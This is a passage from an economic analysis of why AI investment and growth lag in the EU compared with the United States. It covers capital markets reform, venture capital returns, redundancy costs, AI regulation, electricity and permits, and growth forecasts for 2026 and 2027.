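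More private credit would also bring risks. Outsiders cannot easily check what the loans are worth, and some funds now let investors withdraw earlier, which could force those funds to sell loans at a bad time.

### European money in American shares

Euro area residents hold about one-third of their listed shares in US markets, roughly as much as they hold at home. Lagarde put their earnings on American shares in 2025 at almost €200 billion, or 1.3% of euro area GDP. The ECB calculated this from the rise in the value of the holdings since 2024, adjusted for new purchases, so most of it is an unrealised gain that a fall in American share prices could reverse.

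Lane's figures, which run to the end of 2025, show that financial institutions, other companies and households in the euro area have all been adding to their American technology shares. Euro area households had hundreds of billions of euros in American technology by September 2026, according to Euronews' *Why is European money financing the American AI boom?* (2026).

Some of this money is invested abroad through ordinary savings products. Euro area investment funds held €22.1 trillion at the end of 2025, about half of it invested outside the euro area. The largest share and mixed funds available to EU savers keep less than 10% of their assets in the EU. A Belgian who follows the usual advice and moves €10,000 from a deposit into a low-cost global fund may therefore put less than €1,000 into EU companies.

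Euro area residents hold about equal amounts of American and euro area shares, which suggests a strong preference for euro area companies. Listed shares are worth roughly $66 trillion in the United States, or about 216% of GDP, and roughly $11 trillion in the euro area, or about 67% of GDP. An investor who bought both markets in proportion to their size would therefore hold six times as much in American shares.

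The euro area also has to send some savings abroad while it saves more than it invests. The excess is its current account surplus, which fell from 2.7% of GDP in 2024 to 1.6%, or about €250 billion, in 2025. If savers stopped buying American shares but investment in Europe did not rise, they would have to buy other foreign assets, or buy European ones from foreigners, who would then take the money abroad.

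Lagarde argues that the larger benefits of investment arise where companies use the money. She calculates that if the euro area closed a quarter of its 13% gap with the United States in output per hour, it would gain about €500 billion a year, more than twice what its investors earned on American shares. The calculation does not establish that keeping savings in Europe would narrow the gap.

Investors have become more interested in Europe. At the end of 2025, 40% of the institutional investors in an ECB survey planned to increase the share of their money in Europe and 7% planned to reduce it. A year earlier, 8% had planned an increase and 23% a reduction.

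### Stock market listings and acquisitions

A venture fund has to sell its shares eventually, so the price it will pay depends on how soon it can sell them. A fund that expects to sell a stake for €60 million in seven years and wants a return of 20% a year can pay up to €16.7 million today. If a weak stock market delays the sale by five years without raising the stake's value, the fund can pay only €6.7 million. For an investor who joins three years later, the same delay lowers the maximum price from €28.9 million to €11.6 million.

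The price falls by 60% in both cases, although the early investor may never deal with the stock market directly. Founders then have to accept less money or give up more of their company. Limited partners still waiting for cash from an old fund also have less to put into a new one.

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 shows how much a deep market can absorb. The company sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest stock market debut on record, the Associated Press reported. Atomico forecast that all of Europe's start-ups together would raise about the same amount in 2026. The offering equalled about 0.12% of the value of all listed American companies, but would have equalled 0.7% of the value of those in the euro area.

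Investors anywhere can buy shares in the US or Europe, so these percentages are only a rough guide to what a European exchange could handle. But a larger market has more specialists who can value an AI company, and more buyers when early investors want to sell. Listings in the euro area were particularly weak between 2023 and 2025.

Early investors in European companies can cash out without a European stock listing. These companies can list in New York, as Spotify and Klarna did, or sell themselves to a larger company, which may be American. In 2024, for example, the American chip company AMD bought the Finnish AI developer Silo AI for about $665 million. The hyperscalers are also potential buyers.

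Europe's weak exit market therefore probably hurts medium-sized companies more than the most successful ones. A start-up worth €200 million may be too small to attract attention in New York, and if no large company wants to buy it, its investors depend on a European listing.

### The savings and investments union

The Commission launched the savings and investments union in March 2025 to direct more European savings into productive investment. It continues an older project, the capital markets union, and consists of many measures, some of which are EU laws and others only advice to governments.

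| Reform | Obstacle | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Savings and investment accounts with simpler or lower taxes | Households prefer deposits | Commission recommendation, September 2025; governments decide |
| Retail investment strategy | Savers find investment products confusing or distrust them | Informal agreement between Parliament and Council, December 2025 |
| Supplementary pensions package, including new rules for occupational funds | Few funded pensions; uncertainty about risky investments | Commission proposal, November 2025; rules still under review in mid-2026 |
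| Market integration and supervision package | National markets and supervisors differ | Council position, October 2026; parliamentary committee position, December 2026 |
| Securitisation review | Banks have limited room for new loans | Political agreement, October 2026 |
| Withholding tax directive (FASTER) | Investors struggle to reclaim foreign tax | Adopted; national rules apply from 2030 |

The Council of the EU's *Savings and investments union* (2026) describes the market integration package as the centrepiece. Under the position of the Council, which represents the member states' governments, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) would replace national regulators as supervisor of the most important cross-border exchanges and of the largest firms that settle trades and hold securities. An exchange operator could also run trading platforms across the EU under one licence,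 according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026).

Governments weakened the original plan. El Español's *El Ecofin descafeína la supervisión centralizada de los mercados de capitales* (2026) reported that Deutsche Börse and the Spanish exchange operator BME would both escape central supervision, and that Maria Luís Albuquerque, the commissioner responsible, warned that the deal would not achieve its aim of reducing fragmentation. Parliament's economic affairs committee went further than the governments on 7 December by calling for ESMA to supervise all clearing houses and central securities depositories, according to Paperjam's *Le Parlement européen veut élargir les pouvoirs de l'Esma*.

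The committee also adopted a mandate for negotiations with the Council, as the Parliament's centre-right group announced in *Build a real European capital market for European companies*. The EU had hoped for a final agreement by the end of 2026, which left about three weeks to negotiate. Even a strong version of the package would help AI companies only slowly, by making European exchanges larger and more attractive for listings.

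Two other measures have advanced further. Parliament and the Council reached an informal agreement on 18 December 2025 on the retail investment strategy, which changes the rules that protect people who buy investment products, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Retail investment strategy* (2025). The European Commission announced that they also agreed in October 2026 on securitisation, in which banks bundle loans and sell them to investors. A bank that sells €100 million of car loans has room to make new loans, but it will probably lend to borrowers with collateral again.

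Tax relief is the most popular idea for getting households to move savings out of deposits. ECB staff used ChatGPT to analyse 172 commentaries on the savings and investments union and found that 95 supported tax incentives. The research the ECB reviewed suggests that these incentives have a modest effect, because many households prefer deposits even when shares pay much more. Simpler paperwork may help cross-border investment, since the EU has more than 450 different forms for reclaiming withholding tax.

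The revision of the occupational pension rules addresses the shortage of venture capital more directly, because it could make managers less afraid of risky investments. But it can only affect money that pension funds already have. Since most of that money in the euro area is Dutch, the revision would at first matter mainly in the Netherlands, where large pension funds have so far done little to fund AI start-ups.

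## Whether Europe lacks finance or profitable projects

Dutch pension funds have the money to back more AI start-ups, so perhaps they hold back because they expect to earn too little. Some economists think the same of investors in Europe generally. On this view, Europe has enough money for AI but too few projects that would repay it. The argument has four steps:

1. Europe saves more than it invests and sends the rest abroad.
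2. Investors from anywhere in the world can buy shares in European companies.
3. If those companies offered as much profit as American ones for the same risk, investors would fund them just as well.
4. Investors fund them far less well, so European companies must offer less profit.

If this is right, new pension schemes and larger venture funds will disappoint, because their managers will also prefer American companies.

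The argument that Europe lacks profitable projects rather than finance is older than the AI boom. The World Economic Forum's *Why Europe needs more than investment* (2014) used it against the Juncker plan, through which the EU hoped to turn €21 billion of its own money into €315 billion of investment. It argued that European banks already had more than €1 trillion of capital, so another €21 billion in guarantees was unlikely to change what they would finance. Eurofi's *Europe's paradox* (2026) argues that savers choose safe assets they can sell quickly when other investments pay too little to make up for industrial risk and for locking money away. It partly blames more than a decade of very low interest rates.

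### Whether money follows returns

The euro area exports savings, but not all of that money could have gone to AI companies at home. A region can have plenty of savings and still be short of investors willing and able to bear large losses. A household that wants a safe deposit will not buy shares in a start-up, however good the start-up is, and an insurer that buys them has to hold extra capital.

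American firms already provide much of European companies' funding, but foreign investors have less reason to look at small deals. If it costs €400,000 to examine a company properly, that is 0.4% of a €100 million investment but 5% of an €8 million one. A Californian firm will therefore consider Mistral and ignore a promising company in Porto, even if both would earn it the same return before costs.

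Investors tend to prefer companies in their own country, as euro area savers do. If American investors have a similar preference, a European company must offer them somewhat higher returns than an American one to attract the same money. European companies could therefore receive less funding even where returns are equal, so weak funding alone does not show that Europe lacks profitable projects.

The argument that Europe lacks profitable projects rather than finance is much stronger for data centres. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta had the cash to build in any country and already had many European customers, yet investment in data-centre construction stayed relatively low in the euro area. The companies must have expected to earn more elsewhere or been unable to get the power and permits they needed.

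European start-up funding also grew strongly in 2026, while most of the pension and capital market reforms were still proposals. Investors evidently invested more once AI companies looked more profitable, although much of the money came from the US.

### Companies that failed to raise venture capital

The best evidence for a shortage of finance comes from companies that investors turned down. Baumann and colleagues compared EU and American firms that had at least one failed venture capital deal between January 2010 and May 2026. The median EU firm employed nearly twice as many people as the median American one and was growing about 15 percentage points faster. The two were similar in age and patenting.

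A hypothetical example shows why this suggests a shortage of money. Each region has ten start-ups, growing at 5%, 10%, 15% and so on up to 50% a year. American investors have enough money for the best eight, and EU investors for the best four. The two rejected American companies have a median growth rate of 7.5%, and the six rejected EU companies 17.5%. The start-ups are equally good in both regions, but the EU rejects have a higher median because EU investors ran out of money sooner.

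Other evidence makes it less likely that EU investors simply choose badly. Baumann and colleagues found that small and medium-sized EU firms were more likely to receive venture capital if they were younger, growing faster or in information and communication technology.

Other explanations are possible, though. The comparison of medians does not adjust for industry, and a larger share of EU venture capital goes to fields such as cars and capital goods, where a company needs more staff than a software firm of the same value. American engineers also cost more, so an American start-up with the same budget employs fewer of them.

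Investors care about what a company will be worth when they sell their stake, and its current size and growth are only a rough guide to that. A Portuguese company that grows by 40% a year may soon run out of customers at home, while an American competitor growing by 25% has a much larger market ahead. Investors would then be sensible to turn down the Portuguese company because they expect a lower return.

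Deals can also fail because founders reject them. A larger company with growing sales can refuse a low offer and live on its revenue or a bank loan, whereas a small one with little cash usually has to accept. If European investors offer lower prices, as they seem to, more of the strong companies may refuse. That would still be a problem of finance, but it would have more to do with the prices investors offer than with how much money is available.

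The result also covers more than 16 years as a single period. It may explain why fewer EU companies grow large, but not why the gap in AI funding more than doubled in 2025.

### What venture funds have earned

Returns on venture capital are a more direct test. The usual measure is the internal rate of return, which is the yearly rate at which the money investors paid to a fund would have to grow to equal the money they got back plus the estimated value of any shares the fund still holds.

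European venture funds earned poor returns for a long time. *Profitability of Venture Capital Investment in Europe and the United States* (Rosa and Raade, 2006) found them less profitable than American ones. The consultancy BCG cites data from Cambridge Associates, an American investment adviser, showing that European venture funds returned 7% a year after fees from 2005 to 2014. The best-performing quarter of funds averaged 14%. Silicon Continent's *Failure Costs* reports that EU funds returned five percentage points a year less than American funds between 1998 and 2018.

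More recent figures, by contrast, put Europe ahead. *European VC outperforms American VC* (Zwart, 2024) reports that European venture funds returned 20.77% a year over ten years, against 18.18% for North American funds. The figures come from Cambridge Associates and Invest Europe, the industry's lobby group. Europe's lead was smaller over 15 years, at 16.57% against 16.09%, according to Sifted's *European VCs outperform US VCs over 10 and 15 year horizons* (2024).

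Europe's lead in fund returns is too small to rely on. According to Lumen Partners' *The Allocator's Blind Spot*, the data cover 223 European funds and 2,500 North American ones, and one European fund that returned more than 100% a year raises the European average. The result also depends on the period. Confluence VC Weekly's *Europe vs. U.S. VC* reported PitchBook data showing that European funds lost 1.6% over one year and American funds lost 4.9%, but that American funds did far better over five years.

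*Practices of European and American venture capitalists* (Le Pendeven, Verbouw and colleagues, 2026) compares survey answers from 611 European managers at 396 firms with American practice. Returns and failure rates were nearly identical, according to a summary by the financial news site Mondo Visione. Managers have some reason to flatter their own results, but this is true in both Europe and the US.

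These figures weaken the claim that European start-ups earn investors less, but they do not show that Europe could absorb much more money at the same return. Suppose six start-ups would return 30%, 25%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% a year. A region with money for only the best three earns an average of 25%. If it funds all six, the average falls to 17.5%, and the investor in the weakest start-up earns 5%. Scarce money would explain high returns in a small market, but they may also mean that Europe has a few excellent companies and not many others worth funding.

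Pension funds may also judge European venture capital by its older record. A manager who earned 7% a year in the decade to 2014 may not be persuaded by a survey or a two-point lead that things have changed. Poor past returns could therefore cause a shortage of finance now.

Past returns cannot explain why the gap widened after 2023, since Europe's record had improved by then, but expected returns might. Investors who thought a few American companies would dominate AI had good reason to invest in California even if the average European fund had done just as well. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 will probably put American funds well ahead in the next few years' figures.

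### The middle technology trap

One possible reason for lower returns is that European companies still concentrate their research in car making and other mature industries, as Draghi found. In *EU Innovation Policy*, Fuest, Gros and colleagues (2024) call this the "middle technology trap".

Middle technology is a trap because each company's choice to stay in it makes sense. A car maker with 5,000 engine specialists and a million loyal customers can profit from a slightly better engine. It has neither the staff nor the customers for a new language model, so spending the same money on one would probably earn less. After another decade of engine research, the company is better at engines but further behind in software. *Europe's Middle-Technology Trap* (Dietrich, Dorn and colleagues, 2024) similarly finds that innovation in Europe occurs less often in emerging fields.

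Companies account for most of the gap between EU and US spending on research and development, and nearly all of that is in technology. In a presentation, the entrepreneur Oliver Coste (2025) put research spending in 2022 at €300 billion for American technology companies and €54 billion for European ones. In other industries, the two sides spent almost the same amount, between €226 billion and €238 billion each. Government funding was a very similar share of GDP in 2020, at €110 billion in the EU and €150 billion in the United States, according to *Reforming EU innovation policy* by Fuest, Gros and colleagues.

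The trend in venture capital is similar. Software and IT services receive the largest share of venture capital in both regions, but Baumann and colleagues find that this share has stalled in the EU since 2020 and risen in the United States.

Industry mix fits the timing better than most explanations because the recent divergence is concentrated in AI. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, expects American private investment to grow by 40% in real terms between 2021 and the end of 2027, compared with an average of just under 12% in France, Germany, Italy and the UK. *US-Europe Investment Gap Widens Due to AI Surge* (Chandler, 2026) reports that American business investment would have fallen since late 2024 without AI. Obstacles that affect every European industry, such as expensive electricity or strict labour law, should have put the United States ahead in other kinds of investment too.

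Economic growth is similarly concentrated. Hung Tran of the Atlantic Council estimates that IT and AI made up 4.5% of the American economy in 2025 but as much as a quarter of its growth. The rest of the American economy grew by 1.65%, about the same as the whole EU economy. This comparison slightly favours Europe because it excludes the fastest-growing industries only from the American figure.

But an old difference in industry mix explains a growing gap in euros more easily than a growing ratio of American to European spending. If technology companies on both sides of the Atlantic had tripled their 2022 research spending, the gap would have grown from €246 billion to €738 billion, but American companies would still have spent 5.6 times as much. In private AI investment, the ratio more than doubled in 2025, so something else must have favoured the companies that were already ahead. One possibility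 is the cost of training the best models, because only a few developers could raise enough money, and nearly all of them were American.

Fuest and colleagues want the EU to support riskier research. They think its existing programmes, including the European Innovation Council, fall far short of the American Advanced Research Projects Agencies, which fund ambitious technology projects. Supporting riskier research might eventually produce new companies, but it would not make existing car makers better at software.

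### One market with 27 sets of company rules

A European start-up can sell throughout the EU, but it often has to deal with different rules in each country, which makes growth more expensive and lowers returns.

Suppose a company spends €10 million on a product that could earn €1.5 million in each of 20 countries, or €30 million in total. If it could set up once for all 20 at a cost of €1 million, it would gain €19 million on an outlay of €11 million. If it has to spend €0.7 million on lawyers, tax advice and registration in each country, it gains only €6 million on an outlay of €24 million. An investor would find the company much less attractive in the second case, even though the product and customers are the same.

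Lagarde argues that divided markets reduce the reward for growing and divided capital markets make that growth harder to fund. If so, finance and returns are not really rival explanations. She also cites euro-area research finding that when a firm believes the share of its domestic competitors investing in AI has risen by one percentage point, its own expected AI investment rate rises by about 0.6 points. The effect largely stops at national borders, so a Spanish firm responds little to its French competitors' investment.

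The main reform is EU Inc., an optional form of company that the European Commission proposed on 18 March 2026. The Commission argues that companies now face 27 legal systems and more than 60 types of company (reproduced in EOC, *EU Inc. proposal for unlocking the full potential of the Single Market*). A founder could register an EU Inc. online in any member state, and the registration would be valid in all of them. The proposal also covers employee share options and a quicker way to close a company (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

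Member state governments agreed their position on EU Inc. on 23 October, according to the Council of the EU's *EU Inc* (2026). They kept online registration within two days for no more than €100, but removed the central register and the chapter on insolvency, according to EconoTimes' *EU Council Negotiating Position Omits Proposed Central Register for EU Inc* (2026). The founders campaigning for EU Inc. fear that without a central register the new company form will split into national versions. Tax relief on share options would apply only to companies with fewer than 750 employees and no more than €150 million in annual sales.

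Trade unions object for a different reason, which is that rules on employee representation would generally depend on where a company has its registered office. Esther Lynch of the European Trade Union Confederation called this "a loophole factory for multinationals". Parliament had not adopted its own position by late October, and according to Euronews' *EU Inc* (2026), the EU would struggle to adopt the law by the end of 2026, the deadline the Commission had wanted.

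Even the original proposal would remove only part of the cost in the example above. According to the European Commission's *EU Inc*, national employment, social and tax laws would continue to apply in full. A company that hired its first engineer in Italy would still need an Italian payroll and Italian employment contracts. But an investor from Munich or New York would no longer have to learn a new company law for each deal, which could help especially with small investments.

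Divided rules alone cannot have made the gap widen. The EU was just as divided in 2017, when the American lead in start-up funding was less than half its 2026 size. American AI developers also face the same 27 systems when they sell in the EU, but they can recover most of their costs at home first. That advantage grows as models become more expensive, because a company that has to earn back €5 billion needs a large market far more than one that has to earn back €5 million.

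### What it costs to close a failed project

Most attempts at radically new technology fail, so the cost of stopping them matters. Suppose a company invests 100 in a project with a one in five chance of bringing in 600 and otherwise nothing. On average it gains 20:

(1/5 × 600) − 100 = 20

If closing the project after a failure costs another 40, mostly in payments to dismissed staff, the average gain becomes a loss of 12:

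(1/5 × 600) − 100 − (4/5 × 40) = −12

A safer project, with a four in five chance of bringing in 150, also gains 20 on average. It fails only one time in five, so the same closing cost reduces its average gain by 8, to 12. A company that expects high closing costs will choose the safer project, such as a better engine, over the riskier one, such as an AI model.

Coste and the economist Yann Coatanlem believe this explains much of Europe's weakness in technology. *Cost of Failure and Competitiveness in Disruptive Innovation* (Coatanlem and Coste, 2024) estimated that restructuring cost roughly ten times as much in Western Europe as in the United States. Coste and Coatanlem then looked for firmer evidence in the annual reports of listed companies that had announced at least 100 redundancies. The German chip maker Infineon, for instance, reported a cost of €140 million for 500 jobs in 2024,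 or €280,000 each. At average pay of €67,000 a year, that was about 50 months' pay per job.

The averages below come from Coatanlem and Coste (2025), in *Cost of Failure, Disruptive Innovation and Targeted Flexicurity*.

| Country | Average cost per job cut, in months of pay | Redundancy plans used |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 63 | 12 |
| Italy | 52 | 16 |
| France | 38 | 15 |
| Germany | 31 | 18 |
| Netherlands | 31 | 17 |
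| United Kingdom | 18 | 13 |
| Sweden | 10 | 16 |
| United States | 7 | 22 |
| Denmark | 3.3 | 10 |
| Switzerland | 2.5 | very few |

Cutting a job thus costs between four and nine times as much in the five most expensive countries as in the United States. The ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers. Banks, utilities and former telephone monopolies with many long-serving employees push up the Spanish and Italian averages, and the Italian figure is well above the 24 to 30 months that Coatanlem and Coste know from business experience. For Sweden, they counted three companies that disclosed no cost as having paid nothing. American pay includes bonuses and shares, which makes the American cost look smaller when expressed in months of pay. Coste's foundation, which promotes this explanation, helped pay for the research.

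Coatanlem and Coste also find that countries with lower costs spend more on business research in technology and biotechnology, from 0.1% of GDP in Italy to 3% in Switzerland. With so few countries, other differences could easily produce this pattern, such as Switzerland's very large drug industry. Denmark's case is more persuasive because private research there rose sharply after the country combined easier dismissals with generous support for the unemployed, a model known as flexicurity.

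The evidence from AI funding is mixed. By Stanford's count, French AI companies raised about 0.13% of GDP in 2025, close to the 0.15% that Swedish ones raised, even though cutting a job costs nearly four times as much in France as in Sweden. But Mistral alone accounts for a large part of the French figure.

Redundancy costs affect venture capital indirectly, since a start-up with 30 employees can close fairly cheaply. Coatanlem and Coste argue that these costs at large companies also reduce the profits of European venture funds, presumably because those companies buy fewer risky start-ups. Silicon Continent uses their figures to derive a loss in returns of about four percentage points a year, close to the five-point gap between European and US funds between 1998 and 2018. But returns in the two regions have since become similar while redundancies in Germany and France have remained expensive,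 which weakens the support for the argument.

The theory also applies better to some AI projects than to others. If a German company closed a laboratory of 1,000 engineers who each earned €100,000, it would pay about €258 million at the German average, compared with €58 million at the American average. A data centre costing €1 billion might employ 100 people on €80,000 each, and dismissing them all would cost about €21 million, or 2% of the investment. Strict labour law might therefore deter a German company from developing AI models, but hardly from building a data centre.

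Labour law cannot explain the timing by itself, since it was strict long before 2023. But it may have made European companies slower to respond, because companies are less willing to invest quickly in an uncertain technology when projects are costly to close.

Coatanlem and Coste want to relax dismissal rules only for high earners, so most workers would keep their protection. The Commission suggested in January 2025 that the new European company form would reduce the cost of failure, including through labour law. That form, EU Inc., leaves labour law to the member states, and their governments now want to drop its insolvency rules as well. The Commission also promised to study restructuring costs in 2026, using data from individual firms.

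### AI and data rules

Business leaders often blame regulation. Daniel Harenberg of Oxford Economics told Chandler that the United States has "less red tape", and start-up executives complained to the European Investment Bank about European bureaucracy. These are opinions about regulation in general, not estimates of how much investment the EU's AI Act has prevented.

The AI Act could lower returns by adding compliance costs. A company that sells software for choosing job applicants, which the Act treats as high-risk, has to document how the system works, test it and arrange for human oversight. If this costs €500,000, it takes 0.05% of sales at a company with sales of €1 billion, but 25% at a start-up with sales of €2 million. Uncertainty adds to the cost, because investors have to guess how regulators will interpret rules that no court has yet tested.

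The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months so that technical standards would be ready in time. CADE Project's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules* gives the dates that governments supported as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside other products. These dates are now law, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

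The gap between the US and Europe predates the EU's technology rules. American start-ups were already far ahead in 2017, before the EU's data protection law (GDPR) applied. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties that companies complained about most have still not taken effect. Investors could have reacted in advance, since the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, but Coatanlem and Coste date the start of Europe's decline much earlier. They report that Europe's share of the world's business research in technology fell from 22% to 9% over 20 years.

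The UK provides a rough test of whether the AI Act deterred investors, because the Act does not apply to companies that sell only there. Relative to GDP, British AI companies raised a little over half as much as American ones in 2025 by the OECD's count, but only about a sixth as much by Stanford's. Both figures are higher than the EU's. The Act could explain why the UK raised more than the EU, but London was also Europe's main centre for venture capital long before the EU proposed the Act.

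American developers must also follow the Act when they sell in the EU, so it disadvantages European companies mainly because they depend more on European customers and are usually smaller. Regulation may well have widened the gap somewhat since 2023, but the evidence for a large effect is weak.

### Electricity, grid connections and permits

Energy-intensive industries in the EU paid more than twice as much for electricity in 2025 as those in the US, and about 50% more than those in China, according to figures Lagarde cited. Data centres use a lot of power, so this seems a decisive disadvantage for Europe.

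Electricity prices have a limited effect on the cost of AI computing because the chips cost so much. A rack of 72 chips that draws 150 kilowatts, including cooling, uses about 1.3 million kilowatt-hours a year. That electricity costs about $105,000 in the United States, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and $210,000 in the EU, at 16 cents. Bank of Italy economists estimate that putting the rack into service costs about $4.5 million, or $750,000 a year over six years. The total is $855,000 a year in the United States and $960,000 in the EU, a difference of 12%. That could decide where a company builds when everything else is equal, but it can't explain why one region spends several times as much as another.

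Delays can do more damage, because a data centre without a grid connection earns nothing, however cheap its electricity. If a company wants a return of 10% a year, profits that arrive three years late are worth about a quarter less today, even if building costs don't rise. Meanwhile, customers may sign long contracts with other providers, and chips ordered too early become outdated in the warehouse.

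Oxford Economics' *No US-style AI investment boom to drive EU growth* (2026) identifies the main obstacles to AI investment in the EU as slow planning and building permits, too little cheap and reliable electricity, and a shortage of risk capital. Oxford Economics expects the gap with the United States to widen. It considers the Nordic countries and parts of southern Europe attractive alternatives to the traditional data-centre hubs of Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin.

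These exceptions limit how much of the spending gap energy can explain. A company that cannot get power in Frankfurt can build in Sweden or Spain and stay within the EU. Training a model may take weeks and involves no customers, so distance matters little. It matters more for services that must respond almost instantly, such as software that checks card payments. A shortage of sites near the big cities should therefore move many data centres within Europe before it drives them out.

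Energy and permits can help to explain why the gap between US and EU spending widened after 2023, even though many of the constraints are old. A slow permit office that can keep up with applications for two data centres a year will have a long queue when companies want to build twenty. Russia's war against Ukraine had also raised European energy prices shortly before demand for AI computing took off. But these constraints don't apply to most AI start-ups. A start-up in Paris can rent chips in Virginia, so expensive French electricity is no reason for investors not to fund it.

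Policymakers have begun to deal with the delays. In July 2026, members of the European Parliament backed faster permits for power grids and renewable energy, according to the Parliament's *Electricity grids* (2026). The Commission presented the EU's Tech Sovereignty Package in June, and Chandler reports that it includes measures to build data centres faster. If these measures work, American cloud companies will probably benefit first, because they already have the customers and the money.

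## What the gap means for growth in the next few years

A building boom raises economic growth while it lasts, whether or not anyone later makes good use of what was built. Spending on AI has raised American growth in this way since 2023, but it has raised EU growth much less. The boost to American growth is smaller than the amount spent because companies import much of the equipment.

### How data-centre spending enters GDP

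Gross domestic product is the value of what a country produces in a year. Statisticians can calculate it by adding up spending:

GDP = household consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

The first three items include goods from abroad, so statisticians subtract imports to leave only domestic production. An imported chip therefore leaves GDP unchanged.

Suppose an American company builds a data centre for 100, of which 60 pays for imported chips. Investment rises by 100 and imports by 60, so GDP rises by 40. That 40 is the value of what American builders, electricians and equipment makers produce. If the imported chips made up 80 of the 100, GDP would rise by only 20.

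Growth also depends on how spending changes from one year to the next. Suppose companies build one such data centre in the first year, two in the second and two in the third. They add 40 to GDP in the first year and 80 in each of the next two. This spending contributes 40 to growth in the first year, another 40 in the second and nothing in the third, although companies are still spending 200. If they build only one in the fourth year, the fall in spending subtracts 40 from growth.

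This arithmetic assumes that the builders and electricians would otherwise have been idle. In a busy economy, some of them would have been building homes or factories. Oxford Economics' *Global investment growth to stay slow* (2026) finds that American investment outside AI has been weak since mid-2023, and that housing investment is 11% below its 2022 level. High interest rates explain much of the weakness in housing, but if AI projects also drew workers and credit from other construction, AI has added less to growth than the formula suggests.

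### How much AI has added to American growth

The Bank of Italy economists estimate that technology investment added more than one percentage point to annualised American growth in early 2025, but only about 0.3 points after subtracting imports. Hung Tran of the Atlantic Council attributes up to a quarter (0.55 points) of America's 2.2% growth in 2025 to spending on IT and AI, after adjusting for imported equipment.

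The two estimates that subtract imports differ partly because they cover different periods. Early 2025 was unusual because companies rushed to import goods before new tariffs took effect. Tran also counts IT spending that has little to do with AI.

The hyperscalers' accounts provide a rough estimate for 2026. Their combined capital expenditure in the third quarter was $96 billion higher than a year earlier, or $384 billion at an annual rate. As in the earlier calculation, the table assumes that three-quarters of the money was for AI and that companies spent 60% of the AI share in the United States. It uses US GDP of $30.5 trillion.

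| What is counted | Amount | Addition to US growth |
|---|---|---|
| Whole increase in the four companies' spending | $384bn | 1.3 points |
| Only AI spending in the United States | $173bn | 0.6 points |
| The same, if 60% goes on imports | $69bn | 0.2 points |
| The same, if 80% goes on imports | $35bn | 0.1 points |

Dividing the companies' extra spending by GDP gives a contribution to growth of more than one percentage point, which is several times too high. The lower rows leave out other companies' data centres and spending on software and research, so the true contribution in 2026 could well be higher than 0.2 points. But part of the extra spending may reflect higher chip prices, which don't count as real growth.

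### The same calculation for the euro area

Digital investment's share of all investment rose by three percentage points in the United States in 2025, but by only 0.6 points in the euro area. If total investment was about a fifth of GDP in both economies, digital investment grew by about 0.6% of GDP in the United States and 0.1% in the euro area. These figures slightly understate digital investment's contribution to growth before subtracting imports, because they leave out the increase in digital investment that only kept pace with the economy.

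Trade data also show little sign of a boom. The forecasting firm Capital Economics found that euro area imports of computers and components had been flat since late 2022, while American imports had more than doubled, according to Investing.com's *Is Europe being left behind in the AI boom?* (2025). Euro area production of these goods had fallen by about 35%. Spending on all machinery and equipment had barely grown in the euro area in three years, while American spending had grown by around 15%.

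The euro area produces so little of the equipment for an AI boom that it would have to import most of it, as in the example where a data centre costing 100 adds only 20 to GDP. In January 2026 Oxford Economics said AI investment was unlikely to drive EU growth in the near term, partly because the EU's AI sector, though growing rapidly, was still too small and too reliant on imports.

### Forecasts for 2026 and 2027

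Oxford Economics forecasts that private investment will grow by 40% in the United States and just under 12% in the largest European economies between 2021 and the end of 2027, or about 5.8% and 1.9% a year. If private investment is about a sixth of GDP, the difference is about 0.65 percentage points of GDP growth a year, before accounting for imports. Chandler reports that oil prices and tariffs have also held Europe back, so AI is not the only cause.

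In October 2025, Capital Economics forecast growth of around 2.5% in the United States in both 2026 and 2027, compared with 1.0% in the euro area and 1.3% in the UK. It cited Europe's weaker AI investment and slower adoption as key reasons for the gap.

In October 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast a smaller gap. It expected the American economy to grow by 2.3% in both years and the euro area's to grow by 1.1% and then 1.2%, as Kurtenbach reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). If the IMF is right, the American economy will grow by about 2.3% relative to the euro area's over the two years.

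In November the European Commission forecast euro area growth of 1.2% in each year (*Autumn 2026 Economic Forecast shows continued growth amid higher inflation*, 2026). In December the OECD forecast 2026 growth of 2.5% in the United States and 1% in the euro area, with the gap narrowing over the following two years (CFi.CN, *AI投资强劲支撑 OECD上调2026全球增长预测*, 2026).

The table adds two older IMF forecasts, from *IMF Sees Global Growth Slowing to 3.2% in 2025* (Ferreira, 2025) and a news report on the website of the stock exchange operator Euronext.

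| Forecaster and date | US, 2026 | US, 2027 | Euro area, 2026 | Euro area, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital Economics, October 2025 | about 2.5% | about 2.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| IMF, October 2025 | 2.1% | – | 1.1% | – |
| IMF, July 2026 | 2.3% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| IMF, October 2026 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| European Commission, November 2026 | – | – | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| OECD, December 2026 | 2.5% | – | 1.0% | – |

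The economy has also been stronger than the ECB expected. Lagarde said in September that figures released since the bank completed its latest projection pointed to even higher growth in 2026, according to Sengezer in *Lagarde speech*.

The IMF attributes the differences in growth between countries to both the demand for AI and an energy shock, so the growth gap in these forecasts does not measure the value of AI to the United States. War in the Middle East has disrupted oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, and by late October gas in Europe cost more than three times as much as in February. The euro area imports most of its oil and gas, while the United States is a large producer.

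The IMF's October *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assumes that oil will average about $96 a barrel in 2026 and $87 in 2027. Kurtenbach adds that the IMF expects shipments through the strait to resume by March and the boom in AI demand to moderate. If AI spending instead grew as fast in 2027 as in 2026, American growth would probably exceed the forecast.

The Commission forecasts growth of 1.4% for the EU in both 2026 and 2027, close to the average of 1.3% since 2000 that Tran reports. None of the forecasters expects the EU to stagnate. The EU is growing at about its usual rate without an AI boom like the one in the United States, where growth is faster.

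### How earlier forecasts turned out

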